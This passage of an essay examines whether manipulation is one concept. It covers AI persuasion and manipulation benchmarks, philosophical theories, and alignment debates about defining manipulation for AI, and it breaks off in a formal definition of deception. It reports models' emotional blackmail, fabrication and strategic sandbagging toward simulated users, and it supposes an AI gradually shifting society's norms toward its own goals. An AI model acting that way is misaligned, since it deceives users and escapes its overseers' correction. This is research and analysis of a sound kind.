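A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The number of checkable claims again predicted persuasion, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Whether a persuader misled people was therefore almost unrelated to whether they felt misled, so asking users is a poor way to detect deception.

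The 2025 experiments also tested personalisation. Giving the models each participant's political attitudes and details such as age raised persuasion by less than half a percentage point. The models were not given participants' fears or weaknesses, so this small effect does not show that exploiting vulnerabilities fails.

Efficacy, too, may be more than one quantity. The 2026 follow-up cites earlier research in which AI systems' effects on attitudes and behaviour did not correlate. In the DeepMind study, participants in India strengthened their views on policy and health less often than those in the UK and the US, but were more willing to act on them or commit money. That comparison includes people who only read the cards, so it may reflect how people in different countries respond to such studies rather than how AI influences them.

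### Do different kinds of manipulation rise and fall together?

If manipulation were one property, a model that scored high on one kind should usually score high on the others. Benchmarks that score each kind separately can test this. Akbulut and colleagues describe one such benchmark, DarkBench, as covering manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy, sneaking and attempts to keep users engaged.

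Another is the benchmark in *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which scored 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies. Each model had 1,000 short conversations with a simulated user, and another language model rated every conversation from 0 to 10 on each strategy. The models often flattered users, but they never flatly denied a fact in any of the 13,000 conversations. Subtler obfuscation was fairly common. Yue and colleagues think that safety training strongly penalises open denial. If they are right, the result fits the earlier prediction that training can suppress one kind of manipulation and leave others in place.

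Yue and colleagues also report how each strategy's score correlates with the simulated user's resistance to influence. These figures limit how closely any two strategies can correlate with each other. If two quantities have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The table applies this to three pairs of strategies.

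| Pair of strategies | Correlations with resistance | Possible correlation with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional blackmail and fostering dependency | −0.811 and −0.730 | 0.19 to 0.99 |
| Emotional blackmail and fabrication | −0.811 and −0.568 | −0.02 to 0.94 |
| Emotional blackmail and strategic sandbagging | −0.811 and 0.340 | −0.83 to 0.27 |

The first pair must be positively correlated to some extent, as expected, since both strategies work on a user's emotions. Strategic sandbagging is one of the tactics that hide the model's aims or lower the user's guard by feigning weakness. It cannot have a strong positive correlation with emotional blackmail, so a single manipulation score would hide a real difference between them. The middle pair matters most here because emotional blackmail clearly exploits a vulnerability and fabrication is clearly a kind of deception. Their correlation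 could be almost anything from zero to nearly perfect.

Even the third pair only suggests that different kinds of manipulation vary separately across models. The correlations come from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of situation, so they mix differences between models with differences between situations. A single language model rated all 15 strategies, so its overall assessment of a conversation may have affected several scores.

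The situation affects which tactics AI systems use. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports that fabricated information made up 3.9% of tactics in conversations about money and 1.9% in conversations about emotional problems, while guilt trips rose from 2.4% to 5.1%. Because these are shares of a total, they show that the mix changed, but not that each tactic varied independently.

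Results from simulated users also call for caution. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the share of responses with manipulative cues roughly doubled, to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Benchmarks of this kind also measure propensity, which may not predict efficacy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven models they tested on people, but neither Claude model in CogManip had one of the four highest manipulation scores. The two teams may have tested different versions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

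### What do ordinary people count as manipulation?

Judgements by ordinary speakers could show whether the everyday concept of manipulation has one dimension or several. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls for more research on this, including which philosophical theory best matches ordinary use. Existing studies mostly address narrower questions.

*Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* describes an experiment in which participants imagined that another person had influenced their vote, or that a smartphone app had led them to eat more healthily. The researchers independently varied whether the influence worked through reasons and whether the person being influenced had authorised it in advance. Participants noticed both features. This shows that people can recognise influence that does not work through reasons, but it does not show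 that they mean this by "manipulation".

The psychologist Magda Osman asked people to rate how far real examples of influence worked through the unconscious, and how far the person influenced stayed in conscious control. People rated control higher than unconscious influence in political contexts, and lower in therapy. This pattern could reflect two dimensions or only one. If people thought of control as the opposite of unconscious influence, any context that scored low on one would score high on the other.

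Two related studies, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* and *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, also collected separate ratings of features such as free choice. The first used examples from the lives of 961 people. Both covered only manipulation that people are unaware of, so they cannot show whether people also count open pressure, such as Mike's guilt trip, as manipulation.

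Consumer researchers sometimes treat manipulation as a single quantity. *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a study of preselected options for buying green products, measured perceived manipulative intent with four questions. The answers agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.74. But the questions were about whether the option was unusual and what it was for, such as whether it was meant to influence or manipulate the buyer. None covered false claims or personal weaknesses, so the agreement does not show that these belong to the same concept. The study also measured feeling compelled on a separate scale, so its manipulation score would leave out much of what is wrong with nagging.

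None of these studies varied all four candidate components. Researchers could do so by writing several versions of one encounter, each with a different combination of the components. Only twelve of the sixteen combinations are possible, because deception always hides something and so can't occur without covertness. If each component raised ratings of manipulation by itself, people would seem to be adding up several distinct things. If a component mattered only when others were present, "manipulation" would look more like a single concept with several conditions.

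The experiments with AI systems have similar gaps. None directly measured whether an influence bypassed people's deliberation, and none kept a model's honesty fixed while varying how much it exploited people's weaknesses. That comparison would test whether a model that has learned not to lie can still manipulate people through their fears. It would be hard to run because researchers cannot ethically exploit participants' real weaknesses. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes in their experiments low for a similar reason.

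## Is there one property behind the kinds of manipulation?

The components of manipulation, which are bypassing reason, exploiting vulnerabilities, covert influence and deception, could all be symptoms of one underlying property, just as the same disease can give one patient a fever and another a rash. Manipulation could then be a single thing even though few cases show all four.

People seem to have one thing in mind when they talk about manipulation. Joel Rudinow wrote in 1978, as Cohen recalls, that everyone he talked to knew at once what he meant by the word and had examples ready. This is weak evidence for a single property, because grain merchants had no trouble with "heavier" either. A better argument is that the four components leave some uses of "manipulation" unexplained. They don't clearly cover nagging, and they don't explain why frightening a smoker with pictures of diseased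 lungs seems acceptable but frightening a theatregoer about her stove does not. A single property would be worth finding if it explained both.

### Inducing a mistake

The idea that manipulators try to make people fall short of certain ideals comes from Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, explains it with Noggle's own metaphor of psychological levers, which the manipulator moves away from their ideal settings. Different tactics move different levers:

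- *A false belief.* Someone says that their mother is about to visit, so that their partner will clean the house.
- *A misplaced emotion.* Iago makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife.
- *Misdirected attention.* A salesman talks about a car's paintwork to keep the buyer from thinking about its engine.

On this account, deception is simply manipulation that works on beliefs. The account also helps identify which appeals to emotion are manipulative. Fear of lung disease fits the danger of smoking, but the theatregoer's fear does not fit her situation if she has no reason to think the stove is on.

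In 1996 Noggle argued that the ideals that count are the influencer's own, by analogy with deception, since someone who passes on a false rumour they believe is not deceiving anyone. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards this as the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

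Nagging and other kinds of pressure are harder to fit in. Noggle therefore argues more broadly, in *Manipulation* (2025), that all ordinary manipulation is "mistake-inducing". Mistakes now include *akratic* choices, in which people act against their own judgement of what is best. A father who thinks it is wrong to buy his daughter a phone, but buys it because her nagging has worn him down, makes this kind of mistake even though he believes nothing false.

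The new wording also helps with an objection from Klenk. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants people to eat salad and isn't trying to make them choose badly. If manipulation only has to work by inducing a mistake, the manager's aim matters less.

But some people give in to pressure without making a mistake. Another father, whose daughter has nagged just as hard, might calmly decide that a quiet month is worth the price of a phone, and so act on his own judgement. The patient who took a drug to stay on good terms with her doctor may also have made a sensible choice. Noggle could say that nobody manipulated these two people, or that someone tried to and failed. Either answer is awkward, because the pressure was the same and it worked. Noggle's own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it "remains to be seen" whether his claim about akratic choice will convince people.

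### Not caring about reasons

Nagging and lying may be more alike in the influencer's attitude than in their effect on the target. Marcia Baron suggested in 2003 that manipulativeness is a vice, a tendency to influence others too much or in the wrong ways. Noggle objects that someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop also goes too far, but is not manipulating anyone.

Klenk makes a more specific proposal. A person manipulates someone if

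- they aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- they disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. A manipulator may happen to give good reasons, just as a bullshitter may happen to say true things. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician who cares nothing about the environment learns that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk counts this as manipulation because she chose the arguments only for their effect. The same explanation fits James, who argued his cousin out of believing in God to get his money. Both cases are difficult for Noggle's account because the targets reason well from good arguments.

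Klenk's account covers nagging easily, because the teenager does not care whether nagging shows her father a reason to buy the phone. It also covers many things parents do to get small children dressed. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition.

An honest but careless adviser is a harder test for Klenk's definition. Suppose he wants to sell a client a fund and gives her a complete and accurate summary, including the fees and his commission. He does this only because he has found that it closes sales quickly, and he would use flattery if that worked better. She understands the fund and buys it for good reasons. By Klenk's definition the adviser has acted manipulatively, although he told her exactly what a conscientious adviser would have, but few people would say that she had been manipulated.

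Klenk can accept both judgements. His definition applies to the adviser's action, and he says that we need a separate theory of what it is to be manipulated. The drawback is that "he manipulated her" and "she was manipulated" no longer mean the same thing.

Other kinds of carelessness do not count as manipulation. An adviser who wants his client to understand the fund, but does not care whether she gets richer, is not manipulating her. Klenk gives a similar example of a marketer whose poster lists the real benefits of a medicine, but who has no interest in its readers' goals. An adviser who mumbles through the summary and does not care whether his client buys is not manipulating her either, because he is not trying to get her to do anything.

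Threats are harder to classify. An armed robber wants his victim to see a reason to hand over the money, but only because the threat would fail otherwise. If wanting this only to make the threat work is enough to avoid manipulation, then the husband in another of Klenk's examples, who says he will hurt himself unless his wife eats the meal he has cooked, is not a manipulator either. If it is not enough, the robber is a manipulator too. Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation, which means giving up the usual contrast between the two.

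### Operating a person like a machine

Shlomo Cohen published a rival theory within months of Noggle's book. The Journal of Practical Ethics planned two special issues on the subject. De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation: A Debate*, scheduled the first for September 2026, with Noggle and Cohen replying to each other. Four other philosophers are to comment in the second, in March 2027.

Cohen (2025) begins *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* by suspecting that manipulation has no definition. He argues that rational persuasion is usually mixed with other kinds of influence. A doctor who explains a treatment in a warm voice, for example, is giving reasons and also winning trust. So people cannot identify manipulation by checking whether an influence contains anything besides argument. Instead, as features of the influence gradually change, at some point people begin to see it as manipulation.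 On Cohen's view, they see one person operating another like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The history of the word "manipulation" fits this view, since it comes from the Latin for "hand" and people still speak of manipulating heavy machinery.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, describes manipulation as a *cluster concept*. This means that it has a set of criteria, none of them necessary, and that a case is more typical the more of them it meets. Cohen lists ten:

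- the kind of intention behind the influence, and how intense it is;
- whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, or bypasses or subverts rational control;
- how far the influence lacks transparency, and how little people would expect it in the situation;
- its effect on the target, whether it is for the influencer's own sake, and whether it makes the target a pawn in a grand plan.

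This theory belongs partly to each side of the debate. No single criterion is present in every case, but Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, calls treating others as if they were machines the "essence of manipulation". The metaphor connects the four components, since a machine does not deliberate, has buttons to press, is unaware of its operator's purposes, and processes false inputs as readily as true ones. The metaphor may also explain why robbery seems different, because a robber needs a victim who understands the threat.

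However, Cohen argues that the way people see an influence unites the kinds of manipulation. If Janice's friends think Mike is manipulating her and his wife thinks he is just a worried father, it is unclear what further fact could show who is right.

### Two cases under three accounts

The accounts can be compared on two cases from earlier. In the first, Mike openly makes his daughter Janice feel so guilty about worrying her parents that she cancels her trip. In the second, a financial adviser (not the honest one above) lists a fund's real advantages but leaves out its fees and his commission. Cohen does not score these cases, so the last row applies his criteria rather than reporting his own verdicts.

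| Account | Open guilt trip | Selective truths |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle: inducing a mistake | Depends on whose standards count and why Janice cancels | Manipulation |
| Klenk: disregard for revealing reasons | Manipulation, if Mike would have used anything that worked | Manipulation, with a doubt about the wording |
| Cohen: resemblance to operating a machine | Manipulative to some degree | Probably more manipulative |

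All three accounts can explain what the adviser does wrong. On Noggle's account, he directs his client's attention away from the fees, so it does not matter whether she forms a false belief about them. On Cohen's, he hides something for his own benefit in a setting where clients expect frank advice.

Klenk's definition refers only to reasons *for* doing what the influencer wants, and the fund's advantages are reasons for buying it. An adviser who hid the fees but sincerely wanted his client to appreciate those advantages would seem not to count as a manipulator under it. But Klenk also says, more loosely, that manipulators do not care whether they help someone to "adequately assess her situation", and that wording does cover the adviser.

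The accounts classify the guilt trip differently. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty, so by the standard Noggle used in 1996 he is not trying to induce anything faulty and does not manipulate her. By an objective standard, he does manipulate her if her trip does not warrant that much guilt. On the 2025 account, he also does if she cancels while still believing that she should go. Klenk counts the case as manipulation, but Barnhill's story doesn't say whether Mike cares about showing Janice her reasons, and her parents' distress may well be a reason to stay at home. By Cohen's criteria, Mike gets into Janice's head and plays on her attachment to her parents, but he is open about it and is acting partly for her sake.

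Two versions of the story show that inducing a mistake and being careless can occur separately. In the first, Mike chooses his words to help Janice understand what the trip would do to her parents, and he would not have used a method that failed to show her this. But he is wrong about how guilty she should feel, and she cancels the trip out of excessive guilt. By an objective standard he has induced a mistake, though he was not careless. In the second, Mike is careless, since he would have said anything that got her to stay, but Janice makes no mistake in staying, because her guilt is no more than the situation deserves.

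Carelessness and mistake can each occur without the other, so they cannot both be the one property behind all manipulation. The concept might instead split in two, with carelessness making an action manipulative and a mistake making its target manipulated.

### An "or", or a family

Several philosophers have followed Rudinow in defining manipulation with an "or". In the simplest version, manipulation is either trickery or pressure. It can involve one without the other, which counts against Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation combines elements of coercion and deception.

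But, as with Rudinow's own definition, joining the two with "or" does not explain why they share a name. Noggle thinks people should only reluctantly accept that there are two unrelated forms, after a serious search for something in common. That is reasonable, though each failed search makes the conclusion easier to accept.

Felicia Ackerman went further in 1995, describing manipulativeness as having "combinatorial vagueness". Her list of connected features includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and the inhibition of rational deliberation. None of them is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. Cohen makes a similar argument about ethics in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He holds that no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and concludes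 that manipulation is not inherently wrong.

Treating manipulation as a family of features explains why people agree about Iago but argue about cafeterias, though it may explain too much. Even if each of Cohen's ten criteria were simply met or not met, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If people's perceptions determine which combinations count as manipulation, the theory rules out very little in advance.

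### Discovery or redescription?

When physicists grouped motion and heat together as "energy", they could calculate how much heat a falling ball would produce and then measure it. A unifying account of manipulation would likewise be a discovery, and not just a common label, if it led to correct judgements that nobody had built into it.

Klenk doubts that Noggle's 1996 account identifies one property behind every kind of manipulation. To cover every case, he argues, its defenders would need very different kinds of norm, including some that apply to the target and some that apply to the influencer. Every manipulator breaks some norm, so identifying a broken norm explains little. The explanation can also become circular. If voters make a mistake by acting on a politician's insincere influence, then manipulating people roughly means making them break a rule against being manipulated. The word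 "mistake" in the 2025 account is open to a complaint like Klenk's first, since it covers false beliefs, unsuitable emotions, poor attention and weakness of will.

Klenk's own key term, "reason revealing", has the same problem. He admits it is unclear, and suggests that a method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to respond to them. He allows that it may do so through emotion. Anyone applying his definition to Mike must therefore decide when guilt helps a person recognise a reason and when it gets in the way. Noggle's critics face the same question when they ask whether Janice's guilt is a mistake.

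Yet each account is more than a redescription, because it has consequences that could be wrong. Noggle's implies that pressure is not manipulative when the target gives in because they judge it best, and Klenk's implies that the honest but careless adviser acts manipulatively. Both consequences are surprising and look doubtful. But Noggle's idea of misdirected attention does explain why leaving out the fees can be manipulative even when it causes no false belief, and Klenk's idea of carelessness explains what James has in common with a nagging teenager.

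An experiment could help decide between one property and several. Researchers could write four versions of the guilt trip, varying whether Janice's guilt is fitting or excessive and whether Mike cares about showing her reasons, and have people rate whether Mike manipulated her. If only the excess guilt affected the ratings, that would support the mistake account with an objective standard. If only Mike's attitude did, that would support Klenk's account. If either was enough by itself, "manipulation" would look like a disjunction, and if each raised the ratings only somewhat, it would look more like a family. The researchers should also ask separately whether Janice was manipulated, because people may judge her situation differently from Mike's conduct.

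A separate group of people would have to judge whether Janice made a mistake, so that their answers did not depend on whether they thought Mike had manipulated her.

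## Is manipulation like weight, or does it rest on a false picture of the mind?

Cohen thinks people call an influence manipulative when they see one person operating another like a machine. Steven Byrnes doubts the contrast this assumes between people and machines. Everyone's choices have causes, just as a machine's movements do, and he thinks people's idea of manipulation depends on imagining that some choices have no causes.

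Byrnes makes the case in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from May 2026. An ontology here is the set of things a way of thinking assumes to exist. Byrnes works on motivation systems for future brain-like AI, and he wanted a definition of manipulation he could build into one. He looked for an exact counterpart to the everyday idea, of the kind physicists have for many everyday ideas, but did not find one.

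### Tracing an action back to a will

The argument starts from people's habit of treating their own feelings as properties of things, so that a dirty nappy seems disgusting in itself. When they treat surprise this way, people and animals seem unpredictable in themselves, and this apparent unpredictability is the "vitalistic force" mentioned in the first section. The argument then turns to wanting, with the example of someone watching a friend drink coffee. The watcher can't predict the exact path of her hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. The watcher explains this by saying that she wants the coffee, and treats the wanting as having no cause. People think of themselves in the same way, as a self whose free choices nothing else causes.

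Finding a cause for a choice then seems to take something away from the chooser. Byrnes gives the example of ghrelin, a hormone that an empty stomach releases. Someone who thinks about how ghrelin makes them want food may feel a little like a puppet.

Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the action back through Ahmed's decision to what Bob wanted, and stop there, so Ahmed seems to have been Bob's tool. Byrnes thinks people assign blame in the same way. If someone brainwashes another person into robbing a bank, people trace the robbery back to the brainwasher, who therefore seems at least partly responsible.

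But the chain of causes does not stop at Bob, because his wishes have causes too. Someone who could see all the causes would find no uncaused will, Bob's or Ahmed's, that started the chain. Byrnes concludes that the better one can model a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether one is manipulating them. Nobody balancing a pile of rocks wonders whether to let the rocks decide for themselves, and he suspects that very capable AI systems will increasingly see people in a similar way.

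People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they disapprove, even when the methods are alike. Byrnes notes that self-help books offer to teach readers to influence people, not to manipulate them. He sees this as part of the same way of thinking, because a desire that someone is glad to have feels like their own, while an unwelcome one feels like an intrusion. The approval has to come before the influence, since a brainwashed person is happy about it afterwards.

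### True Names

Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no "True Name" that would help with alignment. "True Name" is alignment researcher John Wentworth's term for a mathematical definition that still captures the intended concept when someone optimizes hard against it (*Why Agent Foundations?*, 2022).

His example is a secure electronic device that might leak information by radio. Its designers could require the leaked signal to have zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever adversary might still learn something. In a simple case, the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal is Y = X². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel out, yet anyone who receives Y knows whether X was zero. A better requirement uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one signal reveals about another:

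I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Here p(x,y) is the probability that both X = x and Y = y, and the sum covers every possible pair. In this case the leak reveals 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in X. If the mutual information were zero, no adversary could learn anything about X from the leak.

An approximate definition is harmless if its error is small everywhere. If a proxy never differs from the real goal by more than ε, then the option that scores highest on the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Wentworth worries that optimization tends to lead to new situations, where a definition that used to work may fail badly. The results can look fine at first. He grants that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. For example, the one-time pad, a kind of encryption, was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people have also made disastrous mistakes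 with encryption, and without a proof they may not know which parts of a design matter.

A word that splits into several concepts may need more than one True Name. "Weight" can mean mass or gravitational force, and physicists can define each exactly, but no single definition captures both. So "manipulation" could lack a True Name even if some of its components had one.

### Does manipulation need an uncaused will?

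Philosophers have a similar argument about free will. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, describes the usual form of the Manipulation Argument. In a universe where earlier causes determine everything, someone operates on a person's brain to make them perform some action. The person does not seem responsible for it, but they do not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in that universe, whose actions also follow from earlier causes. So nobody there is responsible for anything. Byrnes draws a different conclusion from much the same premise, that ordinary and manipulated choices do not differ in the way people suppose.

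*Compatibilists* think people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (Moore 2024) lists typical conditions for this: people want to perform their actions, identify with them, and would respond to reasons against them. Moore calls the Manipulation Argument the most powerful current objection to compatibilism. One difficulty is that a manipulated person can meet such conditions. Cyr explains that, on Harry Frankfurt's account, people act with free will if they want to do something and also want that desire to move them to act. Someone just brainwashed into committing a terrible crime could have both desires.

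Some compatibilists reply that manipulation does differ from ordinary causation. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a direct manipulator's activity changes the kind of causal process taking place, so the resulting behaviour is not an exercise of the person's agency at all. This seems to fit brain surgery better than conversation, because an honest adviser's words also become part of the process by which a client decides.

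If compatibilists are right, Byrnes cannot establish his conclusion just by showing that choices have causes. He also needs to show that no difference between kinds of cause matches the line people draw between counsel and manipulation. A concept can also be useful even if someone who knew everything could do without it. An observer who could follow every molecule in a cup of tea would not need the concept of temperature, as Byrnes acknowledges, but everyone else does.

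False pictures can be harmless too. Byrnes points out that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, and that this impression wouldn't matter if he worked at NASA, because he would plan lunar flights with physics. But he finds the same pattern worrying in AI. A system that understood people well would presumably plan with its accurate model of them, so if the concept of manipulation belonged only to an inaccurate model, it would not restrain the system's plans.

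### Do the parts of a mind avoid manipulating each other?

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Wentworth argues that manipulation may have a True Name after all. He suggests that general intelligence works by breaking problems into smaller ones and passing each to a part of the system that can solve it. A part working on one goal might do better by taking over another part and making it work on the same goal, but if this happened all the time, the system could not solve complicated problems. Any general intelligence built this way must therefore have some rule that stops its parts from manipulating one another, and most such systems may arrive at the same natural rule. Wentworth calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it gives a reason to think the rule exists without identifying it.

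Byrnes replied that human minds do not have such separate parts. Suppose someone has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater before going out, and the only way is a very hot dryer that would shrink it. They would still remember that they wanted to look nice. Byrnes compares this to looking at a large painting one patch at a time while keeping the rest in mind.

Wentworth answered that people do get absorbed in a smaller task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they usually notice later and learn from it. Another commenter thought Wentworth's point would hold even if the mind had no separate parts, because something still limits which plans people consider. Someone who needs to buy food might set a reminder, but would not seriously consider making themselves vomit so that they would be hungrier and buy more.

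Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his rule might not apply between people. The parts of one mind can share an overall task, so one part has interfered with another if its influence makes the whole task go worse, but Ahmed and Bob have no such shared task. Byrnes makes a related point about an AI system that wants only paperclips, which would resist any attempt to change this goal simply because it would mean fewer paperclips. People are often still working out what they want, and when they object to manipulation, they are partly objecting to how someone influences that process. A rule that protected fixed goals would not distinguish good influences on that process from bad ones.

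### What survives without the free-will picture

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, thinks Byrnes rejects too much of the ordinary picture of wanting. In a reply to the post, he argues that wanting need not involve anything uncaused. Engineers say that a system controls for something when it acts to push an error towards zero. A thermostat set to 20 degrees controls for that temperature, and we can ask what caused it to do so. Harms accepts that "wanting" has confused associations, but thinks much of the ordinary picture can be saved with a little work.

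Byrnes partly agrees. He says that an everyday concept can be incoherent while a similar, well-defined one captures much of what people mean by it. Arguing about whether the first is "really" the second would then be pointless. He mentions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a compatibilist view of free will in a 1984 book, but wrote in a new preface in 2015 that perhaps he should have recommended dropping the term. So the disagreement is partly about whether to keep a word, and partly about whether anyone can find a replacement that separates counsel from manipulation. The thermostat comparison does not help with the second question, because a person who has been talked into a new goal controls for it just as a thermostat does after someone turns the dial.

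Another commenter described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, one person says false or partly true things that predictably give another person false beliefs, and the second acts on them in a way that serves the first. Byrnes answered that a lifetime of thinking in terms of free will affects what people mean by such words, even when free will doesn't come up in a particular example. He also thought the description depended partly on an observer's sympathy for the person misled.

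The commenter seems to be right about deception. If Bob tells Ahmed that the button turns on a light when it actually opens a door, Ahmed has a false belief, whatever anyone thinks about free will and whether or not they sympathise with him. Even if Bob could foresee every effect of his words, lying would still differ from telling the truth because it would leave Ahmed with a false belief.

Suppose instead that Bob tells Ahmed the truth about the button and, over months of conversation, brings him to want the door open. Ahmed might not believe anything false. We can check a belief about the button against how the button works, but there is no similar fact to check a desire against. Anyone who objects to what Bob did needs another standard, such as what Ahmed wanted before or what he would want after ideal reflection. The first standard would count against every change of heart, and Byrnes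 is unsure that ideal reflection has a definite result.

Prediction matters much more here. If Bob knew which desires each topic of conversation would produce, he could not just give Ahmed information and leave the rest to him, because choosing a topic would mean knowingly choosing a desire. He could pick topics at random, but then he could not give Ahmed the help that a good friend would.

Harms narrows the problem by separating people's basic values from their plans. If an AI system tells someone that a shop is closed, they may no longer want to go there, but their basic values stay the same. If it tells them harrowing stories about pigs suffering, they may come to care more about pigs. Harms objects only to the second kind of influence. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his criticism of this approach, though he still doesn't know a good way to build such an abstract distinction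 into the systems he studies. Much ordinary information is acceptable under Harms's distinction, but the distinction doesn't settle which changes in basic values are good, and some people are glad that a book changed how much they care about animals.

Some components of manipulation could therefore be easier to keep than others if there is no uncaused will. Covert influence doesn't need one, because it depends only on whether Ahmed knows Bob's aim. Influence that skips deliberation doesn't need one either, because an argument and a subliminal image both cause things in the brain, but only the argument works by making someone think. Corrupted deliberation is less secure, since it requires a standard of good deliberation. Exploiting vulnerabilities may be the hardest component to keep. Someone who could predict a person perfectly could move that person as reliably with a sound argument as with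 an irrational fear, so calling the fear a vulnerability requires a view about what ought to move people, or about what this person would choose on reflection.

### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

Splitting "weight" into two quantities raised no moral question, because the word never carried a moral judgement. Calling a salesman manipulative, however, is usually a complaint about him. Researchers can describe what he did in neutral terms, such as how many false beliefs he caused, but they still have to decide whether the moral criticism is part of the definition. If it is, nobody can apply the definition without making a moral judgement. If it isn't, the definition may count harmless influence as manipulation, or miss influence that people have good reason to resent.

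People can also disagree about whether the same conversation was manipulative, and more measurement may not settle this the way reading a scale properly settles a disagreement about weight. Consent does not always settle it either. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that manipulation becomes guidance or therapy when people consent to it. Another replied that some clients who agreed to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them. People who consent are partly predicting that they will be glad afterwards, and they can be wrong.

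Finally, unlike stones, people respond to theories about themselves. Shoppers who learn how countdown clocks work may start to ignore them, so a tactic can become less effective because someone studied it. And if a regulator defines manipulation as making false claims, sellers can switch to frightening people with true ones.

Influence can even change the standard by which people judge it. Byrnes fears that an AI system with goals of its own could gradually shift a society's norms towards those goals while following the norms of the day at every step. One commenter imagined an AI system whose goal was a world full of pink ponies and which used only methods that its user would not consider manipulation at the time. The commenter expected this to lead to severe manipulation by their present standards, even though their future self would disagree. Weight did not have this problem, because an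 object being weighed cannot change the standard used to weigh it.

These differences matter less for some components of manipulation than for others. Researchers can count false beliefs without agreeing on why they are bad, although a manipulator who knows about the count may change tactics. To count bad changes in people's values, researchers must first agree on what makes a change bad.

### Dropped, divided or partly kept

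Scientists have dropped some terms altogether. In the early nineteenth century, many chemists believed that living things contained a vital force, and that nobody could make the substances found in their bodies without it. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made one of these substances, urea, in his laboratory. The idea survived this experiment, but scientists gradually abandoned it as they explained one process of life after another without it.

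Weight was divided instead, because physicists needed both mass and gravitational force. Impetus falls between the two cases. In the fourteenth century, the French philosopher Jean Buridan said that a thrown stone kept moving because the thrower had put an impetus into it. He held that a stone had more impetus the more matter it contained and the faster it moved. In Newton's physics, a moving body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, so no internal cause is needed. Physicists gave up Buridan's explanation, but they still use momentum, which is very close to his quantity.

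"Manipulation" could turn out to be like impetus. People might stop believing that a manipulator's uncaused will replaces the target's, but still measure false beliefs and hidden aims. It is less clear what would remain of the idea of wrongly changing someone's desires. For that idea to be more than a name for changes people dislike, someone would need a standard that could distinguish a truthful conversation that helped a person work out what they value from one that led them astray. That standard could not rest only on whether anyone approved of the result.

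## Can manipulation be defined mathematically?

An AI developer who wants a system to avoid manipulating people needs a definition that a computer can apply. Researchers have proposed several, and the most developed one covers only deception.

### Deception in a game of bluff

The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues published this definition in 2023. They used *structural causal games*, diagrams that show what each player can see, what each decision affects and what each player gains. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain it with a game between a signaller, S, and a target, T. In the diagram, circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow means that one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow means that a player sees something before deciding. The game has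 four parts:

- *X (circle).* S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak.
- *A (square).* S sees X, then defends or retreats.
- *B (square).* T sees A but not X, then attacks or holds back.
- *Payoffs (diamonds).* S gets 2 points if T holds back, and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one.

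S does best by always defending, and T does best by attacking only when S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending, but if it honestly retreated, T would attack and S would get only 1 point.

The definition of deception depends on two others, and all three refer only to behaviour. Let φ be a proposition, such as "S is strong".

- T *believes* φ if T acts as it would on observing that φ is true, and would act differently on observing that φ is false.
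- S *intentionally causes* B if S would be content to follow a different policy were B certain to happen anyway.
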